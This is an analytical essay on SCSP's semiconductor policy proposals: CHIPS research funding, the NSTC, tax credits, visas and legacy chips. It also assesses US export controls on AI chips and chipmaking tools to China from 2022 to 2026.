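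The CHIPS Act's $11 billion in research money was due to run out in 2027, and SCSP asked Congress to continue it. The money comes to $2.2 billion a year over five years, while the industry spends roughly $50 billion a year on research. SCSP argued that public research is still worth funding, citing an estimate that each extra federal dollar raises total research spending by $8. That estimate comes from a consultancy study that SCSP commissioned, and it seems high.

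Commerce had chosen a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run the NSTC, with awards worth $7.4 billion. In early 2025 Brady Helwig, who had worked on the 2023 plan at SCSP, and Arrian Ebrahimi criticised the centre as too slow and too dependent on industry consensus in a rebuilding.tech paper, *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. This was a personal view, not an SCSP position. They argued that starting over would waste time and wanted Congress to fund the centre for another five years. Their model was Imec, a Belgian research centre that got more than half its money from the Flemish government in its first decade and so did not have to become a contractor for big chip companies.

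The Commerce Department started over in August 2025, when it cancelled Natcast's award. It said the department itself had broken a federal law against setting up corporations to act as agencies without specific permission from Congress. Justice Department lawyers had approved the arrangement but later changed their minds. Natcast dismissed its staff the next month. GAO puts the loss at $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning time.

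Under a new April 2026 charter, Commerce plans to run the NSTC itself. By May it had not approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the law requires it to involve. Commerce has also created a way to invest in companies as part of an NSTC fund, but had no timeline for bringing in private partners. The new arrangement is far less independent than SCSP wanted, since officials say they changed course to match the administration's priorities. No SCSP response to the end of Natcast is known.

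Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for all the research programmes, and had spent only about $507 million in total. The cancellations included a $285 million institute for digital twins, which are computer simulations of factories and their machines. SCSP had proposed digital twins for chip research in 2023. Commerce also ended one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging, another SCSP priority, and left the other two under review.

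Several of SCSP's other proposals have done better. It had suggested using particle accelerators to make light for lithography, and the Commerce Department gave xLight $150 million to do this. It had also wanted AI to speed up the discovery of materials, and SandboxAQ received $500 million to do this for chipmaking. In October 2026, four more companies won up to $389 million for work on power chips and materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Nothing shows that SCSP influenced these choices, but they suggest that its list of technologies was sensible. However, separate awards to companies do not give researchers a shared place to build and test prototypes, which SCSP considered the main thing missing in the United States.

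### The research tax credit and visas

SCSP also wanted companies to do more of their own research in the United States. Maykish and colleagues proposed raising a tax credit, the Alternative Simplified Credit, from 14 to 28 percent for strategic technologies. The credit applies only to research spending above half of a company's average over the previous three years.

Take a firm that spends $1 billion on qualifying research every year. Half of its three-year average is $500 million, so the credit applies to the other $500 million:

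| | At 14 percent | At 28 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Credit per year | $70 million | $140 million |
| Share of research budget | 7 percent | 14 percent |

The firm would get the extra $70 million a year without doing any more research. The credit also rewards additional research at less than the headline rate. If the firm spends an additional $100 million in one year, it gains $14 million in credit at the current rate, but the higher average reduces its credit by about $2.3 million in each of the next three years, so it keeps about $7 million. At the doubled rate it would keep $14 million. That is a real incentive, but it is expensive because most of the cost to the Treasury would be for research that firms already do.

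The credit does not cover research equipment, a large expense for chip companies, so SCSP also asked Congress to let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. The 2025 tax law did this and restored an immediate deduction for research done in the United States, but it did not change the 14 percent rate.

SCSP's workforce proposals have been less successful. About 40 percent of highly skilled chip workers in the United States came from abroad, and SCSP cited estimates that the industry would be short about 90,000 workers. It wanted Congress to exempt people with relevant doctorates from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. It also proposed green cards for foreign students who finish science and engineering doctorates at American universities and plan to work on chips, and a new visa for innovators in the industry. In September 2025 the Trump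 administration instead put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country.

### Legacy chips

SCSP worries that China could come to dominate legacy chips by building too many factories. Maykish and colleagues cite a projection that Chinese firms would add capacity for 900,000 wafers a month in the older part of the legacy range, from 50 to 180 nanometres, within three to five years, while the rest of the world would add 1.1 million. Subsidised Chinese chips could drive other makers out of business, and Beijing might then hold back supplies. SCSP also fears that a Chinese manufacturer could hide a flaw in a chip that lets someone steal data or switch off a power station.

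SCSP proposed that the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea pool their demand to keep non-Chinese chipmakers in business. They would steer enough purchases towards non-Chinese chips that a company could build a fab and count on customers. They would begin with a joint study of the Chinese expansion, then consider common security rules and coordinated tariffs. Coordination matters because a tariff in one country alone pushes cheap chips into the others and does little about Chinese chips that arrive inside finished products such as washing machines.

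Other proposals deal with those hidden chips. Companies that supply the government or critical infrastructure would have to disclose where their hardware components came from, in a list known as a hardware bill of materials. Commerce would then rate chips meant for critical infrastructure as high, medium or low risk. The disclosure would help a power company that does not know what is in its own equipment, but it would not reveal whether a chip had been sabotaged. Such flaws are extremely hard to detect, so the ratings would depend heavily on who made the chip and how well inspectors knew the supplier. SCSP does not estimate what the disclosure would cost, or how much more buyers would pay for non-Chinese chips.

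The United States has since used tariffs, but has mostly acted alone. It doubled its tariff on Chinese chips to 50 percent in January 2025. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found China's policies on legacy chips unreasonable and announced a further tariff, set at zero until June 2027.

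## Keeping advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China

On 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in American export policy in a speech at an SCSP summit. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had worked on a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips. The old approach was close to what NSCAI had recommended eighteen months earlier.

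Under a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves as American chips improve. The simplest way to widen the lead is to set a limit and leave it there. Suppose that each new generation of American AI chips is twice as powerful as the last, and that officials start by letting China buy chips two generations old:

| | Best American chip | Sliding limit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
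| Today | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| One generation later | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| Two generations later | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| Three generations later | 800 | 200 | 25 |

Under the sliding limit, the best American chip is always four times as powerful as the best one China can buy. Under the fixed limit, it is 32 times as powerful after three generations, without any new decision by officials. But once Chinese companies can make a chip that scores well above 25, American firms cannot legally sell them anything worth buying.

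Sullivan pointed to Russia, which had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment after the sanctions of early 2022. China is a much harder target because it has a large chip industry and far more money to spend on it.

### Chokepoints and fading leverage

SCSP made its own case for controls two months later, in its economy report. In 2018 Chinese experts had identified 35 chokepoints, including lithography machines and software for designing aircraft. SCSP thought these gave Washington significant leverage, but warned that it "may be fleeting" because China was developing substitutes. Controls also take time to work. SCSP concluded that the United States should act soon, and with the allies whose companies make much of what China needs.

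This follows only if China would develop substitutes at about the same speed whatever Washington did, but controls could plausibly speed up that development and so help end the leverage sooner. A Chinese company that can buy good foreign chips has little reason to take a risk on a worse local supplier. Under an embargo it has to buy locally, which gives the local supplier the revenue and practice it needs to improve.

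Critics raised this objection from the start. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), published on the day of Sullivan's speech, warned that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little to slow Chinese innovation. Four years later, Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026) covered a report that reached that conclusion.

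The usual reply is that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 programme in 2015, and Maykish and colleagues put state support for Chinese chips at more than $200 billion over two decades. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that strict controls would now do little to increase China's push for self-sufficiency, because Beijing already knows that Washington could cut it off at any time. That seems right about the present but is less convincing about the past, since earlier American restrictions helped make Beijing aware of this risk. A Chinese state newspaper published the 35 chokepoints in the months after Washington cut off ZTE's supply of American parts in April 2018.

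The effect of export controls also depends on which products they cover. A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but they will find it harder to serve those customers if chipmaking machines are banned too. The worst combination is strict controls on chips and lax controls on machines. The United States and its allies have come close to it, since immersion lithography machines were still reaching China in 2026.

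### What SCSP recommended in 2022

SCSP wanted Washington to apply the foreign direct product rule more widely. The rule covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Officials had used it against Huawei in 2020 and against 28 more Chinese organisations in October 2022. SCSP suggested extending it to ZTE, whose market share was rising while Huawei struggled, and to whole sectors such as quantum computing. It noted that sector-wide use works best where the United States and its allies control most or all of a technology.

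SCSP also thought the existing controls were too easy to get around. Suppliers to Huawei and SMIC had received licences worth billions of dollars even though both companies were on the Entity List. BIS reviewed many of these applications under a presumption of denial, which leaves room for exceptions. SCSP wanted a flat policy of denial for the more than 600 Chinese organisations on American blacklists. For sensitive goods, it wanted to extend this policy to every Chinese company and any company elsewhere with Chinese owners. It argued that Beijing was merging its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that officials could no longer tell safe buyers from dangerous ones.

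Rules based on ownership would block many shell companies, but also many harmless buyers. BIS tried a milder version in September 2025, when it extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule for a year that November, under a trade truce with Beijing. SCSP's less controversial advice was to give BIS more money and better software for tracing companies and checking licences.

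SCSP argued that the four existing international export control regimes were out of date. They focus on weapons of mass destruction and require consensus among their members, which include Russia in three of the regimes and China in one. SCSP proposed smaller groups, each made up of the countries that lead in a particular technology. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking machines in 2023, but they did so under national rules, without a new regime. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the task of coordinating allied controls with that of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Unlike the Soviet bloc, China is a major customer of the companies whose sales the allies would have to restrict.

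SCSP proposed limits on American investment in China to address a gap left by export controls. American firms took part in 58 investment deals in China's chip industry from 2017 to 2020, and SCSP thought that their expertise often helped China more than their money. It proposed that American investors should not fund and advise a Chinese startup whose technology would need an export licence if it had been developed in the United States. Biden ordered a screening system for outbound investment in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules for chips, quantum computing and AI took effect in January 2025. Congress wrote a version of the system into law in December 2025.

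The CHIPS Act prohibits firms that receive its grants from expanding leading-edge production in China. SCSP's last proposal was to put similar conditions on federal support in other strategic industries, and to have them cover advanced research in China as well as factories. These conditions are fairly easy to enforce because the government can ask for its money back, but they don't affect firms that never apply for support.

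### Controls and faster innovation

A year later, in the *National Action Plan*, Maykish and colleagues called measures to protect chip technology "warranted" and even essential, but "no substitute" for faster innovation by the United States and its allies. They expected China to make gains despite the controls. In the endnotes, they reported that SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips in small numbers and that the Chinese company YMTC had taken the lead in one kind of memory.

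This was more a change of emphasis than a retreat. The 2022 report had called strengthening American technology necessary but not sufficient, and the 2023 plan said much the same about controls. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) similarly argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so Washington should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment.

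The two policies can work against each other. Toolmakers fund their research from sales, and China is one of their largest markets. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the controls will cripple American toolmakers, and cites an April 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls had cost affected American suppliers about $130 billion in market value. "Cripple" looks too strong, given how much the AI boom has since raised demand for chipmaking machines. But SCSP does not say how much lost research it would accept to slow China down.

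### The rules from October 2022 to May 2025

SCSP welcomed the October 2022 rules. It wrote that the rules would significantly damage China's chip industry and related sectors such as AI if officials implemented them robustly. Searches turn up no SCSP position on any later decision.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the October 2022 controls as an attempt to hold back China's AI ambitions a month before ChatGPT made the importance of AI obvious. BIS restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, so Nvidia slowed the data connection and sold China the H800, which matched the restricted H100 in computing performance. According to The Wire China, officials realised their mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023.

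The delay weakens the most popular argument against controls. After DeepSeek released its cheap and capable models, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to be efficient. The engineers' gains in efficiency were real, but DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. If BIS had acted faster, the company might have had to use the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H100's computing performance. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the limit was badly drawn than that controls are futile.

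In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more kinds of chipmaking machine, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* sets out. American negotiators also wanted allies to stop servicing advanced machines already in China. The expectation, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains, was that without foreign engineers the machines would produce so many faulty chips that output would suffer badly. This remains largely untested because foreign companies kept servicing machines. Chiu judged in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (October 2026) that China's own immersion lithography machines were not ready for production but that this foreign help was speeding their development.

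The Biden administration's last big decision on chip exports was the AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The rule was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. ITIF (2025) objected that it pressed other countries to choose between the United States and China, and that some might choose China.

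The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* predicted that deals between governments would replace it, with a higher risk of chips leaking to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it was reasonable in the short term to repeal the rule and add controls on smuggling hotspots such as Malaysia and Thailand, but warned of "lopsided deals" that would give away valuable technology for illusory trade concessions.

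### The H20 and H200 sales

The administration also changed its policy on direct chip sales to China. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and orders. The administration reversed itself that summer, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

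In December 2025 Trump said China could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, and in January 2026 BIS issued a rule to allow it. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, and IFP says the H200's processing performance is almost ten times the earlier limit. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that officials defended the sales as "strategic obsolescence", since the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips.

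This is the sliding scale that Sullivan had told SCSP's audience he was abandoning. Supporters argue that Chinese companies that rely on American chips will spend less on Chinese ones, and that the income helps American firms stay ahead. Opponents object to the number of chips China could buy. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, calculated that capping sales to China at half of American sales would allow it almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese fabs to produce that year. It also called the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

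Beijing's reaction is probably the best evidence so far on whether selling chips keeps China dependent. *Regulations and Implications of Selling Nvidia's H200 Chips* reports that the Chinese government blocked H200 imports "unless necessary", which some experts took as a tactic to get the newer Blackwell chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that H200 sales would help Chinese AI firms in the short term but did not appear to alter China's push for domestic chips. If so, Washington cannot restore its leverage by lifting controls, though imposing them in 2022 may still have done harm.

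### Remote access and the bills before Congress

Chinese companies have also been able to use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and Kurland (2026) discussed it with colleagues two days later in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. A week later BIS put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

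Not everyone thought this was enough. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced several export control bills, as WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to put three measures into the annual defence bill. The bills in play were:

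- the Chip Security Act, under which companies would have to verify that AI chips stay where the buyer is allowed to have them;
- the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China;
- the Match Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking machines.

Congress was still considering tighter controls in early December. Of the proposals, the Match Act is closest to SCSP's 2022 advice and would do the most to address the imbalance between controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines.

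How urgent export controls seem depends partly on what people expect from AI that helps build better AI. Rhodium Group describes a camp, including the AI company Anthropic, that believes the United States has a short window in which its lead in compute could prove decisive. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his allies see such self-improvement as part of normal progress, and argue that tighter controls would only push China towards self-reliance.

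### Whether the controls work

China is still far behind in producing AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that sources in the US government put Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 at 200,000, while others put it at 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year, about five for every Ascend even on the higher estimate, and each Blackwell is much more powerful. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that Chinese AI chips are falling further behind, in large part because of the controls.

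The higher estimate overstates Chinese fabs' output because it includes chips that TSMC made. Huawei had obtained them through another company, and The Wire China puts the number of dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of each chip, at hundreds of thousands or more. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to check their customers more carefully. Chips are also smuggled into China, though the scale is very uncertain. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled in during 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000.

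The trend looks better for China in chipmaking machines. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cites an analysis that found Chinese toolmakers had reached a maturity that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier. He adds that Huawei was building fabs in Shenzhen and hoped to make 7-nanometre chips there at commercial scale as early as 2026. Even if it succeeded, Huawei would still be far behind TSMC, which started mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018.

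IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* notes that leaders of Tencent and Alibaba, as well as DeepSeek, have acknowledged that the controls hurt. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who expected tighter rules to limit access to advanced computing somewhat while speeding the switch to Chinese chips. It also cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading American and Chinese models could widen through 2027.

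Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios allow a rough test of the claim that controls defeat themselves. In one scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, he enforces strict controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

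| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave a bigger American lead in both columns. Critics argue that strict controls would make Chinese output grow quickly, while the softer policy would keep it slow. If they are right, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it would be twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under the softer policy. The critics' case is stronger after 2030, when a China with a fast-growing chip industry could keep catching up and Washington would have much less left to withhold.
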